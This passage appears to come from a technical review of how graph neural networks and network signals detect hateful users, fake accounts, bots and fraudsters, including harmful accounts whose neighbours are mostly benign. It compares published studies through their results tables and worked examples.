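A low-homophily band in a citation network contains papers on every subject, whereas on a platform it would contain harmful accounts with benign neighbours and benign accounts with harmful neighbours. A single accuracy figure for the band would combine missed harmful accounts with false accusations against benign ones, so a platform would need a separate figure for each class.

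The feature-only classifier may also be weaker at detecting abuse. The words in a paper on diabetes reliably indicate its subject, which its authors have no reason to disguise, whereas a scammer has a reason to write like an ordinary user. If the scammer succeeds, the feature-only classifier would miss the account too, and the 17-point gap seen on PubMed would shrink or disappear because both classifiers would do badly.

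### New communities

A detector also meets unfamiliar neighbourhoods when a platform applies it to a community that was not in its training data. Das and colleagues tried this by training on one platform and testing on the other. H stands for the hateful class:

| | Macro F1 | Precision (H) | Recall (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter to Gab, attention GNN | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Twitter to Gab, text only | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
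| Gab to Twitter, attention GNN | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Gab to Twitter, text only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The GNN kept much of its performance in both directions. Ties helped a great deal on Twitter, where users often used offensive words without hateful intent and the text classifier raised many false alarms. The GNN still missed half of Twitter's hateful users, and the results don't show whether those were the isolated ones.

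Both samples came from similar selection procedures and concerned the same kind of harm, which probably made the transfer easier. Verhoeven, Mishra and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models*. Their GNNs classified articles and tweets rather than accounts, using the users who had shared or written them. The researchers trained the GNNs on 17,617 celebrity gossip articles, some of them fake, and measured success by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

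On unseen articles from the same network, an ordinary GNN scored 0.86 and a text classifier scored 0.48. A simple rule based on the kind of article the sharers usually shared, and not on the text, scored 0.72. Much of the GNN's success could therefore have come from patterns specific to particular users, which are useless in a network with different users.

Verhoeven and colleagues then tested the models on a network of articles about COVID-19 and on a collection of racist, sexist and harmless tweets. The models received between 4 and 16 labelled examples of each class from the new network. The best scores were 0.17 on the COVID-19 articles and 0.14 on the tweets, even counting models trained specifically to adapt quickly. Prior training on the gossip network helped little. With 4 or 8 examples per class, a model that started from random weights did better on the tweets than one already trained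 on the gossip network.

These scores show that near-perfect results on one network can be a poor guide to results on the next. They do not show that neighbours caused the lower scores, because the topic changed along with the network, and for the tweets the task also changed, as did the kind of tie, from sharing to authorship. Verhoeven and colleagues tested a text classifier only on the gossip network, so we cannot tell whether ignoring the ties would have worked better on the others.

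Their error analysis is more relevant to homophily. The tweets were the same collection in which an earlier GCN had let an author's other posts "eclipse" the racist ones. Here the suspected error was the reverse, with harmless tweets classified as racist or sexist because of their authors' other tweets. Many harmless tweets came from authors who mostly wrote racist or sexist ones, and the best model's F1 on harmless tweets was between 0.32 and 0.36, while random guessing would have scored 0.58. Verhoeven and colleagues offer the influence of the other tweets only as a possible explanation, and they suspect that the pattern results from how the collection was built, around a few prolific racist and sexist authors.

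### Hatemongers on three platforms

*Social Hatred* (Marzea, Israeli and Tsur, 2025), a more recent study, gives text a stronger role. It compared ways of detecting "hatemongers", users who promote hate, on Twitter, Gab and the loosely moderated Parler. The Twitter users had all written the triple parentheses that antisemites put around Jewish names, though some used them innocently, for example to represent a hug.

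A language model first scored each post for hate. One text-only method then counted a user's hateful posts, and another used the whole distribution of the user's scores, so that many mildly suspicious posts could add up. A third method combined the user's own count with the average counts of the user's followers and of the accounts the user followed. The table gives the F1 for the hateful class. The last row is calculated from the share of hateful users, about a quarter on each platform.

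| | Twitter | Gab | Parler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of hateful posts | 0.633 | 0.388 | 0.412 |
| Distribution of post scores | 0.815 | 0.540 | 0.450 |
| Own count and neighbours' counts | 0.826 | 0.414 | 0.519 |
| Best of four GNNs | 0.825 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| Flagging every user | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.403 |

Adding the neighbours to the simple count helped on all three platforms. But on Twitter a better summary of the user's own posts did almost as well, and on Gab it did much better. Parler was the only platform where neighbours added something that neither text method supplied. Marzea and colleagues conclude that social context significantly improves detection, which is too general for these results. The scores typically varied by about 0.05 between test rounds, so the differences of around 0.01 on Twitter are too small to be meaningful.

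On Gab, the best GNN was hardly better than flagging every user. Das and colleagues had found a clear benefit from ties on the same platform, with the same type of attention GNN. The two studies used different labelled users and text features, so the disagreement has several possible explanations. One is that Das and colleagues drew their users from tiers based partly on reposts, which would have favoured a model that uses ties. Whatever the reason, the value of neighbours can differ even between two samples from the same platform.

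In one example, a hateful Twitter user had too few clearly hateful posts for the counting method to flag, but hateful neighbours pushed the user's score in a combined model over the threshold. A model that used only the ties also caught this user, but it gave most of the surrounding accounts a very high probability of being hateful too. The example does not test a user with the same posts and benign neighbours, who by the same arithmetic would stay below the threshold.

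The study does not break down its results by local homophily, and it tested only users in the largest connected part of each network, where a chain of ties links every user to every other. This excluded everyone with no ties in the data, who on Parler made up about 2.4 million of the 3.1 million users who had posted.

On Gab and Parler, an isolated harmful account could still be in the connected part of the network because it has benign neighbours. But the Twitter network contains only people who had used the triple parentheses. A hateful user with hundreds of ordinary friends, none of whom had used the symbol, would have no ties in that network and would drop out of the test.

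There seem to have been few such users. About 15% of the roughly 1,000 labelled Twitter users were hateful, compared with 26% of the 532 in the connected part, which leaves about 15 hateful users among the 470 or so outside it. So nearly all of the known hateful users in this community, which shares an antisemitic symbol, had ties to others who used the symbol. The figure is weak evidence about hateful users elsewhere, who may not belong to such a community.

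### Why few studies report results by local homophily

Recent work on fraud and bots often describes the problem without measuring recall on harmful accounts with benign neighbours. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still lists dilution by legitimate neighbours as one reason standard GNNs do poorly at detecting fraud. *Dual-channel Heterophilic Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2025) starts from the case of fraudsters in benign communities.

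Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning*, counted the neighbours of benign users in three fraud datasets. Fraudsters were mostly near benign users with few ties, while well-connected benign users had mainly benign neighbours. These counts don't measure how often a detector finds fraudsters in those positions.

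Studies more often report overall scores. He and colleagues found that, on two bot datasets, GNNs designed for heterophily generally beat those that assume homophily. This is consistent with benign neighbours hurting detection, but the higher scores could also come from bots with mixed neighbourhoods or from fewer false alarms among humans.

Some new test data exclude isolated accounts by design. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026) uses artificial data on travel fraud, in which members of a fraud ring share devices and internet addresses only with one another. Many types of tie therefore have a homophily of exactly 1. The data are suitable for testing whether a detector can find rings, but a detector with a perfect score might still miss a fraudster who works alone.

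Missing labels are probably the main obstacle to measuring local homophily in such tests. In the Gab network of Das and colleagues, the average user follows about 290 others, of whom about five would have a label if labels were spread evenly. In the Twitter network, the average user retweets 23 others, of whom about one would have a label under the same assumption.

Researchers could get around this without labelling anyone else. The Gab tiers do not depend on the labels of a user's neighbours, and the low tier contains 57 hateful users who had little connection to the main users of hate terms. Cross-validation puts every labelled user in the test set once, so it would produce a prediction for each of the 57. If a detector found half of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish it from one that finds 80%, and to show whether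 the attention GNN still outperforms the text classifier on the users least connected to other hateful users.

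## Network signals that do not require harmful neighbours

If all of a harmful account's neighbours are benign, their labels give no reason to suspect it. The network can still provide other signals, including the neighbours' other connections, how the account gained its contacts, and how much it differs from them. A platform therefore does not have to rely only on the account's own posts and profile.

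### Strong preferences and friends of friends

The clearest demonstration is Altenburger and Ugander's study of gender on Facebook. They found little gender homophily at American colleges, but some students had many more female friends than expected and others many more male friends, regardless of their own gender. In all 97 college networks, these differences were larger than chance would produce. Altenburger and Ugander call this pattern monophily, for "love of one".

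Suppose 90% of a student's friends are women. Two friends picked at random are both women 81% of the time and both men 1% of the time, so they have the same gender 82% of the time. This is true whether the student is a man or a woman, so the friends can resemble one another without resembling the student who connects them. This likeness between accounts two steps apart is called friend-of-friend similarity.

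Actual preferences were milder. Altenburger and Ugander measure their spread with a number φ:

variance of preferences = φ × h × (1 − h)

Here h is the average share of friends who have the student's own gender, and φ is 0 if everyone of that gender has the same underlying preference. At Amherst College, h was close to 0.5 and φ was 0.04, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1. A student with a fairly strong preference for female friends might have a friend group that is 60% women. On these figures, two friends of the same student share a gender about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One pair provides almost no evidence, but students at these colleges had more than 70 friends on average, so a method can combine the evidence from thousands of pairs.

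### One-step and two-step votes

Altenburger and Ugander hid the gender of some students and compared ways of guessing it. A one-step vote uses the share of women among a student's friends. A two-step vote uses the share of women among the friends of those friends, counting each person once for every friend they have in common with the student.

An older method, LINK, treats every account in the network as a yes-or-no feature: the student either is or is not friends with it. A standard statistical model, logistic regression, then learns a weight for each of these features from the students whose gender is known. LINK looks like a one-step method because it uses only direct friendships. However, it never uses the friends' own labels. Altenburger and Ugander show this with a simplified version, in which friend i has the weight

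weight(i) = log( (F(i) + 1) / (M(i) + 1) × n(M) / n(F) )

F(i) and M(i) are the numbers of women and men among person i's friends whose gender is known, and n(F) and n(M) are the totals in the network. If the totals are equal, a friend with 59 female and 39 male friends has a weight of log(60/40), with one added to each count. Being friends with this person multiplies the odds that a student is a woman by 1.5, whatever this person's own gender.

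The one-step vote did poorly, as did a method that spreads labels through random walks. The two-step vote did considerably better across the colleges, and LINK performed strongly at Amherst. The contrast was sharper in synthetic networks. When preferences varied but there was no homophily, the one-step methods had no predictive power, while the two-step vote and LINK still worked well. All of the methods worked when there was only homophily.

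In a survey of American high schools, each pupil could name at most five boys and five girls as friends, which strongly limited homophily. But the survey did not limit incoming nominations, so some pupils received them mostly from one gender, a pattern LINK could use.

Guzun (2026), in *Per-Node k-Hop Label Homophily Predicts GNN Accuracy in Multi-Label Node Classification*, found a related pattern in three networks, none of which concerned abuse. A node's label similarity to nodes exactly two steps away predicted a GNN's accuracy on that node better than its similarity to direct neighbours. Two steps remained the most predictive distance when Guzun changed the number of layers, so this distance seems to reflect the networks rather than the depth of the model. The study offers only minor support because it is a bachelor's thesis on data in which each node has several labels.

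### Accounts that contact the same people

The same reasoning could apply to two scammers who never meet but contact the same victims. Suppose the 100 harmful accounts in the scattered version of the invented network are job scammers, and they all choose their 20 contacts from the same 200 job seekers. Each job seeker then has ten scammers and ten benign accounts as neighbours. If job seekers have no ties to one another, the votes come out as follows:

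| | Harmful share, one step | Harmful share, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers | 0% | 47% |
| Job seekers | 50% | 0% |
| Benign accounts with one job seeker as a neighbour | 0% | 2.6% |
| Other benign accounts | 0% | 0% |

The one-step vote labels every scammer as benign and flags the victims. The two-step vote finds all the scammers, because nine of each job seeker's 19 other neighbours are also scammers. Edge homophily is still 0.98 and adjusted homophily is still −0.01, so neither measure would show that the network had become useful. Moderators also do not need to find every harmful account first. If they had found only half of the scammers and counted the rest as benign, an undiscovered scammer would still have a two-step share of about 24%.

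The vote can also rank honest accounts above scammers. Suppose each job seeker's ten benign neighbours in the example are honest recruiters, who also have 20 job seekers as contacts. A recruiter's two-step share is then 10/19, or 53%, which is higher than a scammer's. The vote identifies accounts that contact job seekers, whatever their reason for doing so.

Research on fake accounts supports part of this reasoning. Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023), in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks*, studied the friend requests that new Facebook accounts send and receive before anyone has answered them. Their detector, PreAttacK, gives each existing user v a ratio:

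ratio(v) = share of fake accounts' earlier requests that went to v / share of genuine accounts' earlier requests that went to v

For every request a new account sends, PreAttacK multiplies the odds that the account is fake by the recipient's ratio. It treats incoming requests similarly, using how often the sender has previously sent requests to fake and genuine accounts. A small constant in each share prevents a recipient with no earlier requests from producing a ratio of zero or infinity. Apart from such details, PreAttacK is the simplified version of LINK with friend requests in place of friendships.

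Suppose a new account has a 5% chance of being fake, and it contacts three people. For each of them, a fake account is three times as likely as a genuine one to make contact. If the contacts are independent, the odds that the account is fake rise from 1:19 to 27:19, a probability of 59%, even if all three recipients are genuine users.

Breuer and colleagues tested PreAttacK on more than a million accounts that joined Facebook in one week. Its AUC was above 0.75 after an account had sent two friend requests, and about 0.9 after 20 requests sent or received. Among fakes that eventually befriended a genuine user, the median account sent or received 29 requests before its first such friendship. PreAttacK could therefore often detect a fake account before it had befriended any genuine users.

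A comparison version that used only the general rates at which fake and genuine accounts contact one another was barely better than guessing on sent requests. The recipients' labels were therefore of little use, but it was very informative to know which particular people the new accounts had approached. This is probably the best evidence that two-step signals can find isolated harmful accounts, although the study does not report recall separately for fakes that contacted only genuine users.

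The AUC of 0.9 is again compatible with low precision. If 5% of new accounts were fake and the scores in each class followed a normal distribution with the same spread, only about 43% of the accounts flagged by a cut-off that caught half of the fakes would be fake. The labels came from Facebook's other classifiers several months later, so a fake that all of them missed counted as genuine.

Applying this result to scammers, groomers or harassers is an inference. Fake accounts may contact some of the same people because their operators use similar tools, whereas two unrelated offenders on a large platform may seek the same kind of victim without approaching the same person. Ties alone would not connect these offenders, so a detector would need features that describe the victims, such as their age or what they post about. PreAttacK also learns less from people who have received few requests.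 If no other offender has approached an offender's targets, both one-step and two-step votes fail.

### How an account gains its contacts

An isolated harmful account may still gain contacts in an unusual way, and the Renren detector relied on this. To choose its three features, Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 Sybil accounts with 1,000 genuine ones, all of which volunteers had checked by hand.

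One signal was how often other users accepted an account's friend requests (26% for Sybils, or fake accounts, and 79% for genuine accounts). People usually send requests to someone they already know, while the Sybils approached strangers. Another signal was how often an account sent requests. A cut-off of 40 requests per hour caught about 70% of the Sybils without flagging any genuine account.

The third feature was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among an account's friends who are friends with each other. Measured on each account's first 50 friends, it averaged 0.0386 for genuine accounts and 0.0006 for Sybils. Fifty friends form 1,225 pairs, so on average about 47 of those pairs were friends for a genuine account and fewer than one for a Sybil. Real friendships tend to come from a school or a workplace, where people also know one another.

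None of these features depends on whether an account's friends are harmful. A Sybil with only genuine friends is therefore no harder to detect than one with Sybil friends. A machine-learning classifier correctly identified 99.0% of the Sybils and 99.3% of the genuine accounts. A simple rule with one cut-off per feature did about as well, correctly identifying 98.7% of the Sybils and 99.5% of the genuine accounts.

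These figures come from a test with equal numbers of Sybil and genuine accounts. Sybils made up about 0.6% of Renren's accounts, and at that rate the simple rule would flag almost as many genuine accounts as Sybils. (The detector Renren actually used adjusted its cut-offs over time.) Renren's earlier methods had already caught every Sybil in the test, so the test provides little evidence about fakes those methods missed.

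The approach also depends on an offender contacting strangers who do not know one another. A hateful user whose friends are relatives and old classmates would have an ordinary acceptance rate and clustering coefficient, and an offender who targets the members of a single club might too.

The rate at which an account's friend requests are rejected, one of the features in the 2011 Renren study, had become a much weaker signal on Facebook by 2020. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020) examined new Facebook accounts and found that many fakes, like many genuine users, rarely or never had a request rejected. The rejection rate alone generally gave an AUC below 0.7. One likely reason is that Facebook already blocked most fakes during or shortly after registration, so those that remained were harder to recognise.

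The detector SybilEdge gets more information from friend requests by considering who accepted or rejected each one. More than a third of Facebook users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind of account, genuine or fake, as the other. If a person accepts nearly all genuine users but refuses most fakes, a rejection from that person is strong evidence that an account is fake. An acceptance from someone who accepts everybody is not evidence either way, so a fake cannot look more genuine by collecting such friends.

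Using only these responses, SybilEdge had an AUC of 0.80 for accounts that had sent more than 15 requests. Adding the choice of recipients, much as PreAttacK later did, raised the AUC to 0.91. In a separate test on about a million users in one country, the best detector that assumed homophily never exceeded 0.77, and it was no better than guessing for the accounts that had sent the most requests. Breuer and colleagues attribute this largely to new fakes that had befriended many people who accept requests indiscriminately.

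SybilEdge tolerated errors in its training data fairly well. With 30% of the labels reversed at random, its AUC still exceeded 0.80 for accounts with more than 20 requests. Systematic errors are harder to handle, because if the existing classifiers consistently missed one type of fake account, the recipients those accounts preferred would appear in the training data to be people whom genuine users prefer.

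The researchers also reviewed SybilEdge's false positives and found that many were genuine users who had sent large numbers of unwanted requests. They consider flagging such users desirable. That may be true if the platform only limits further requests, but these users are not fake.

Both Facebook studies predate the most capable language models. If fake accounts use these models to write better profiles and messages, people could become more willing to accept their friend requests, which would weaken any signal based on rejections. Better writing would have less effect on a signal based on whom an account contacts.

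### Differing from one's neighbours

A detector can also treat a mismatch between an account and its neighbours as suspicious in itself. *Truncated Affinity Maximization* (2023) starts from what it calls one-class homophily: normal nodes connect to nodes of their own kind much more strongly than abnormal nodes do. Since the labels are unknown, it uses similarity between features as a substitute. The basic score is

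anomaly(u) = −(average similarity between u's features and those of each neighbour)

The method measures the similarity of two nodes as the cosine of the angle between their lists of features, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. It needs no labelled accounts. It also learns new features that make neighbours as similar as possible, so that nodes that still differ from their neighbours stand out.

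Mismatch does not help in every network. In the earlier example with one aggressiveness score, each neighbour's score has a mean of 0 when the harmful account is isolated, so subtracting the neighbours' average only adds a little noise.

The subtraction becomes valuable when communities differ. Suppose the normal level of aggression varies between communities with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because gamers insult one another more than gardeners do, and each harmful account is 3 above the level of its own community. If an account's 20 neighbours all belong to its community, the AUCs are roughly:

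| | Own score | Own score minus neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated harmful accounts | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Harmful accounts with half harmful neighbours | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Comparing accounts with their neighbours makes an aggressive gardener easy to distinguish from an ordinary gamer. The comparison helps much less in detecting harmful accounts with many harmful neighbours, since those neighbours are aggressive too, and an account with only harmful neighbours would not stand out at all. Mismatch is therefore most useful for finding harmful accounts with few or no harmful neighbours, which averaging over neighbours detects least well.

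An anomaly score still measures how unusual an account is, not whether it does harm. A retired person who joins a group of teenage gamers, or a recent immigrant, may differ from their contacts as much as an offender does. An offender who resembles the people they target will have a low score. Inferring a difference in labels from a difference in features therefore relies on an assumption, and its accuracy probably varies with the kind of harm.

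### When heterophily is harmless

As Mao and colleagues stressed, an ordinary GNN can handle heterophily that follows a regular pattern. *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dating networks, where most ties join people of opposite genders. Ma, Liu and others had already shown that standard GNNs can do well on some networks with low homophily, though Platonov and colleagues note that such results came mainly from synthetic or partly synthetic data.

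In the dating example, heterophily is harmless because men and women have very different neighbourhoods. Such a difference is hard to achieve when one class is rare. In the scattered network, harmful and benign accounts both have almost entirely benign neighbours. Heterophily could still be harmless if the benign neighbours of harmful accounts had something else in common, as the job seekers do.

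Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, propose testing for harmlessness directly. They compared a GCN with the same model without the averaging step, and then did the same with a simpler linear model. If averaging made both models worse, they called the heterophily malignant. If it made both better, they called it benign, and if the two comparisons disagreed, ambiguous. (The words describe the effect of the ties on a classifier and have nothing to do with whether accounts are harmful.)

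Edge homophily alone would not have predicted the categories. Averaging lowered the GCN's accuracy from 93% to 80% on the BlogCatalog dataset, which has an edge homophily of 0.40, but raised it from 89% to 95% on Wiki-cooc, which has a lower edge homophily of 0.34.

Errors in a dataset can also make heterophily look harmless. In a network of Wikipedia pages called Chameleon, averaging appeared to raise accuracy from 47% to 64%. Platonov and colleagues found that 1,387 of its 2,277 nodes were duplicates, so a model could get a test page's label by matching its links to those of a training page. Without the duplicates, Luan and colleagues measured a rise from 38% to only 41%.

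A network's category also depends on the model used to test it. Luan and colleagues classify a network of words from an article on the Roman Empire as malignant because their GCN was 49% accurate with the ties and 66% without them. On the same data, Platonov and colleagues got 74% accuracy with a GCN and 66% with a model that ignored the ties. Their GCN had extra layers and shortcuts that carry a node's earlier features past the averaging step. Poor results from one simple GNN are therefore not enough reason to call a platform's network malignant.

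### Banned crowd workers

The Tolokers dataset provides the closest test of these ideas on rule-breaking accounts. It covers 11,758 people who did small paid tasks on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, 22% of whom were banned from one of the projects. Two workers have a tie if they worked on the same task, and the average worker has about 88 ties. The features describe each worker's profile and performance.

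Adjusted homophily is 0.09 and label informativeness is 0.01, so a single tie provides very little information about a worker's label. The ties still improved detection considerably. Platonov and colleagues report an AUC of 0.73 using only the workers' own features and 0.84 using a GCN. Adding a list of each worker's ties to the features, as LINK would, gave 0.79.

One explanation is the number of ties. The published figures imply that about 40% of a banned worker's neighbours were banned, compared with 31% for other workers. This nine-point difference is useless with one neighbour, but with 88 independent neighbours it would be nearly twice the random variation in the share of neighbours who were banned. The neighbours are not independent, because everyone who worked on a task is tied to everyone else who did, but weak evidence from many neighbours can still add up.

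The same figures imply that banned workers had nearly twice as many ties as others. Some of the GCN's advantage may therefore come from how much people worked rather than whom they worked with. A feature-only classifier given the number of ties might recover part of that advantage.

The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Luan and colleagues measured only a small rise, from 0.75 to 0.77, with their simpler GCN. They also list Tolokers as homophilous because its edge homophily is 0.59, whereas Platonov and colleagues chose it as an example of heterophily because its adjusted homophily is low.

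A tie in Tolokers means that two people took part in the same activity, whether or not they ever communicated. It is more like two scammers answering the same advertisement than a scammer writing to a victim. The data therefore support using shared activities as evidence, but they do not test ties between offenders and their targets.

Platonov and colleagues found a smaller benefit where ties do represent contact. In the question-answering dataset with an adjusted homophily of 0.02, a tie means one user answered another's question. The task was to predict which users would still be active at the end of a year, and a GCN raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.76. The 3% who were no longer active include deleted as well as blocked accounts, so some may simply have left.

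## Models designed for harmful accounts with benign neighbours

Researchers have designed many GNNs for networks in which connected accounts differ. In the scattered version of the invented network, such a GNN can at most stop the neighbours' features from diluting the account's own. To outperform a feature-only classifier, it needs extra information, such as which accounts elsewhere on the platform behave the same way.

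### Separating features and preserving differences

The simplest repair is to store an account's own features apart from its neighbours', as GraphSAGE does. H2GCN, a model from 2020, adds more distant accounts and keeps the results of earlier rounds. In simplified form, it describes each account by a list:

[own features, average over neighbours, average over accounts two steps away]

The two-step average can help find isolated accounts that share targets. In the earlier example, 100 scammers and 100 honest recruiters contact the same 200 job seekers. Suppose again that each account has one feature, with a mean of 3 for harmful accounts and 0 for benign ones. The scammers and recruiters then have a two-step average of about 1.5, and everyone else's is about 0. The account's own feature then only has to separate the scammers from the 100 recruiters, rather than from all 9,900 benign accounts.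 With a cut-off of 1.5 on that feature, H2GCN could find 93 of the scammers and wrongly flag about seven recruiters. The feature alone would find the same 93 but wrongly flag about 660 benign accounts.

The two-step average does not help detect a scammer if no other scammer contacts any of the same targets. Like GraphSAGE, H2GCN can also learn unsuitable weights from clustered training data.

FAGCN combines a low-pass filter, which adds the neighbours' average to the account's own features, with a high-pass filter, which subtracts it. The model learns how much of each to use. With the single feature from before, the mean values are:

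| | Own feature plus neighbours' average | Own feature minus neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, half of the neighbours harmful | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful, all neighbours benign | 3 | 3 |
| Benign, all neighbours benign | 0 | 0 |

Isolated harmful accounts stand out more than clustered ones on the difference, but less on the sum. A model that keeps both columns can detect both kinds if its training data contain both.

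BWGNN uses a larger set of such filters. He, Gan and Yu (2026), in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection with Dual-Path Graph Filtering*, give the formula:

W(p, q) = (L/2)^p × (I − L/2)^q / (2B(p + 1, q + 1))

L is a matrix that compares each account with its neighbours, I leaves features unchanged, and B sets the scale. If every account has the same number of ties, L/2 turns a feature into half the difference between the account's value and its neighbours' average, and I − L/2 turns it into half their sum. Each filter therefore takes differences p times and sums q times. BWGNN fixes the total p + q, applies every filter with that total, and trains a neural network to combine the results. With a total of 1, the two filters produce half the values in the table's two columns.

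These filters preserve the contrast between an isolated account and its neighbours, but whether the model uses that contrast depends on training. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grad* that training gradually turns adjustable filters into low-pass filters because benign accounts vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. If so, BWGNN could smooth away the differences it was designed to preserve.

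### Removing misleading ties

If a model could remove every tie between a harmful and a benign account before averaging, each harmful account in the scattered network would have no neighbours left and would keep its own mean of 3. Benign accounts would still average over about 20 others, which removes most of their random variation. With the GCN's earlier cut-off of 0.79, recall on isolated accounts would rise from 0.2% to about 99%, with about two false alarms.

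No model can remove exactly the misleading ties, because that requires knowing the labels in advance. Models have to estimate which ties are misleading, usually from features. A benign account with unusual features would therefore also lose its ties, and without averaging over its neighbours, the model could misclassify it as harmful.

CARE-GNN learns a measure of similarity from labelled accounts and keeps only each account's most similar neighbours. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to decide how many to keep for each type of tie. This helps detect a fraudster who has both benign and fraudulent neighbours, since the model can drop the benign ones. If all the neighbours are benign, however, any that the model keeps will also be benign.

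Results for CARE-GNN vary widely between studies. In *GADBench*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on ten datasets of fraudulent or otherwise unusual accounts, reviews and transactions. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores about the share of unusual cases in the dataset. With 100 labelled Yelp reviews, CARE-GNN scored 68.7%, and none of the six other models in that comparison exceeded 28.5%. With 100 labelled Amazon reviewers, it scored 59.0%, well below BWGNN's 81.7%. Yang, Cheng and colleagues trained CARE-GNN on 40% of the same Yelp reviews, far more than 100, but measured only 36.6%. Differences in how teams set up a model can evidently affect its score more than its design does.

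GHRN also removes ties that seem to join nodes with different labels. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba, 2026) describes it as BWGNN on a pruned network, so comparing the two models shows roughly what pruning adds. Tang and colleagues found that, after tuning, both models had an average precision of 49.6% over nine datasets. On the tenth, a friendship network called T-Social, GHRN scored 86.8% and BWGNN 78.9%. BWGNN did better on the Yelp reviews, scoring 61.5% to GHRN's 55.4%. In Perosino and colleagues' tests, the two models' averages were within half a percentage point of each other.

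Pruning therefore improves detection in some networks and worsens it in others. None of these comparisons gives separate results for fraudsters with only benign neighbours, the accounts that pruning is meant to help detect.

### BotHP's two encoders

BotHP, the bot detector of He and colleagues, keeps a feature-only classifier's view of each account alongside a GNN's. It has two encoders, networks that turn an account into a list of numbers. One is an existing GNN, and the other is a small neural network that uses only the account's own features. A fusion step gives each encoder's output h a score and converts the two scores into weights:

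s = q · tanh(W × h + b)

weight(own) = e^s(own) / (e^s(own) + e^s(network))

Training determines the values of q, W and b. The final description of the account is the weighted average of the two outputs. For example, if the own-feature score is 2 higher than the network score, the account's own features receive 88% of the weight.

BotHP's weights can differ from account to account, whereas the GraphSAGE rule in the earlier example gave the neighbours' average ten times the weight of every account's own feature. BotHP could in principle rely on an isolated bot's own features and on a clustered bot's neighbours. But the formula scores each of the two outputs without reference to the other, so the weights do not directly depend on how much an account differs from its neighbours.

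Before training on labels, BotHP learns from all accounts without them. It has four tasks:

- reconstruct an account's hidden features from its neighbours
- reconstruct an account's features from an incomplete copy of them
- make the two encoders' outputs for the same account similar
- group similar accounts, wherever they are in the network

The grouping task addresses bots that one operator has spread across a platform. BotHP places a number of centres among the accounts' descriptions and assigns each account partly to every centre, with larger shares for closer ones. In a simple version of the formula, the share is proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance), so an account at squared distances of 1 and 3 from two centres belongs two thirds to the nearer one and one third to the other. BotHP then squares the shares and rescales them, which gives 80% and 20% if the groups are equally large,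 and trains the encoders to bring the original shares closer to these sharper values. This moves the descriptions of similar accounts closer together even if no chain of ties connects the accounts.

The grouping could link an isolated bot to similar bots, but it could just as easily link it to humans with similar features, because it does not use labels. The task of making the two outputs similar may also work against isolated bots, since a contrast between a bot's own features and its surroundings is one of the few signs that could reveal it. The task helps on average, as removing it lowered overall accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points on the two test datasets, but He and colleagues do not report its effect on bots with human neighbours.

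### Results on bots

The table shows the average results of five runs, in percent. RGT is the GNN that BotHP uses as its network encoder here.

| | TwiBot-20 accuracy | TwiBot-20 precision | TwiBot-20 recall | MGTAB accuracy | MGTAB precision | MGTAB recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.45 | 80.25 | 92.06 | 88.03 | 85.05 | 67.11 |
| FAGCN | 85.80 | 83.18 | 92.44 | 89.39 | 82.97 | 76.15 |
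| H2GCN | 86.46 | 84.46 | 91.88 | 89.27 | 78.74 | 81.47 |
| RGT | 86.51 | 84.73 | 91.34 | 89.84 | 88.51 | 69.45 |
| BotHP | 87.73 | 85.02 | 93.84 | 91.52 | 85.99 | 81.61 |

On TwiBot-20, H2GCN was three percentage points more accurate than the GCN, entirely because it flagged fewer humans as bots. That is useful, but H2GCN also found slightly fewer bots, so the result is not evidence that it recovers isolated ones. BotHP found more bots than the GCN, with recall 1.8 points higher.

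The results on MGTAB, where most of a bot's neighbours seem to be human, look more promising. The GCN missed about 90 of the roughly 275 bots in the test set, while BotHP missed about 50. BotHP's precision was also slightly higher, so it did not find more bots simply by flagging more accounts. One would expect this pattern if averaging had hidden bots among humans and BotHP had recovered some of them.

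However, the feature-only encoder may not be the main reason BotHP finds more bots. When He and colleagues pretrained RGT with three older methods that have no such encoder, recall on MGTAB rose from 69.5% to between 81.0% and 81.5%, almost the same as with BotHP. Learning from unlabelled accounts may therefore explain most of the increase. BotHP's advantage over those three methods on MGTAB was mainly in precision.

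He and colleagues removed each encoder in turn, together with its pretraining tasks. Without the feature-only encoder, accuracy fell by 0.89 points on TwiBot-20 and by 0.83 on MGTAB. They conclude that this encoder matters more in the less homophilous network, TwiBot-20. But the two losses differ by only 0.06 points, which is less than the variation between runs, and the loss on MGTAB is about eight of roughly 1,020 test accounts. Removing the encoder also increased the number of errors by a larger percentage on MGTAB (10%) than on TwiBot-20 (7%).

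Removing the network encoder lowered accuracy more, to 85.59% on TwiBot-20 and 87.26% on MGTAB. The remaining feature-only model, which ignores ties, was still about two percentage points more accurate on TwiBot-20 than the GCN, which uses plain averaging, although the feature-only model also had the benefit of pretraining.

### Linking accounts by similarity

Some recent fraud detectors add new ties between similar accounts. Yang, Cheng and colleagues developed one of these, Grad, for the payment platform WeChat Pay, where fraudsters imitate ordinary users' transaction histories. By their measure, fraudsters there were 83.2% similar to benign users, compared with 41.8% in a standard dataset of Amazon reviewers.

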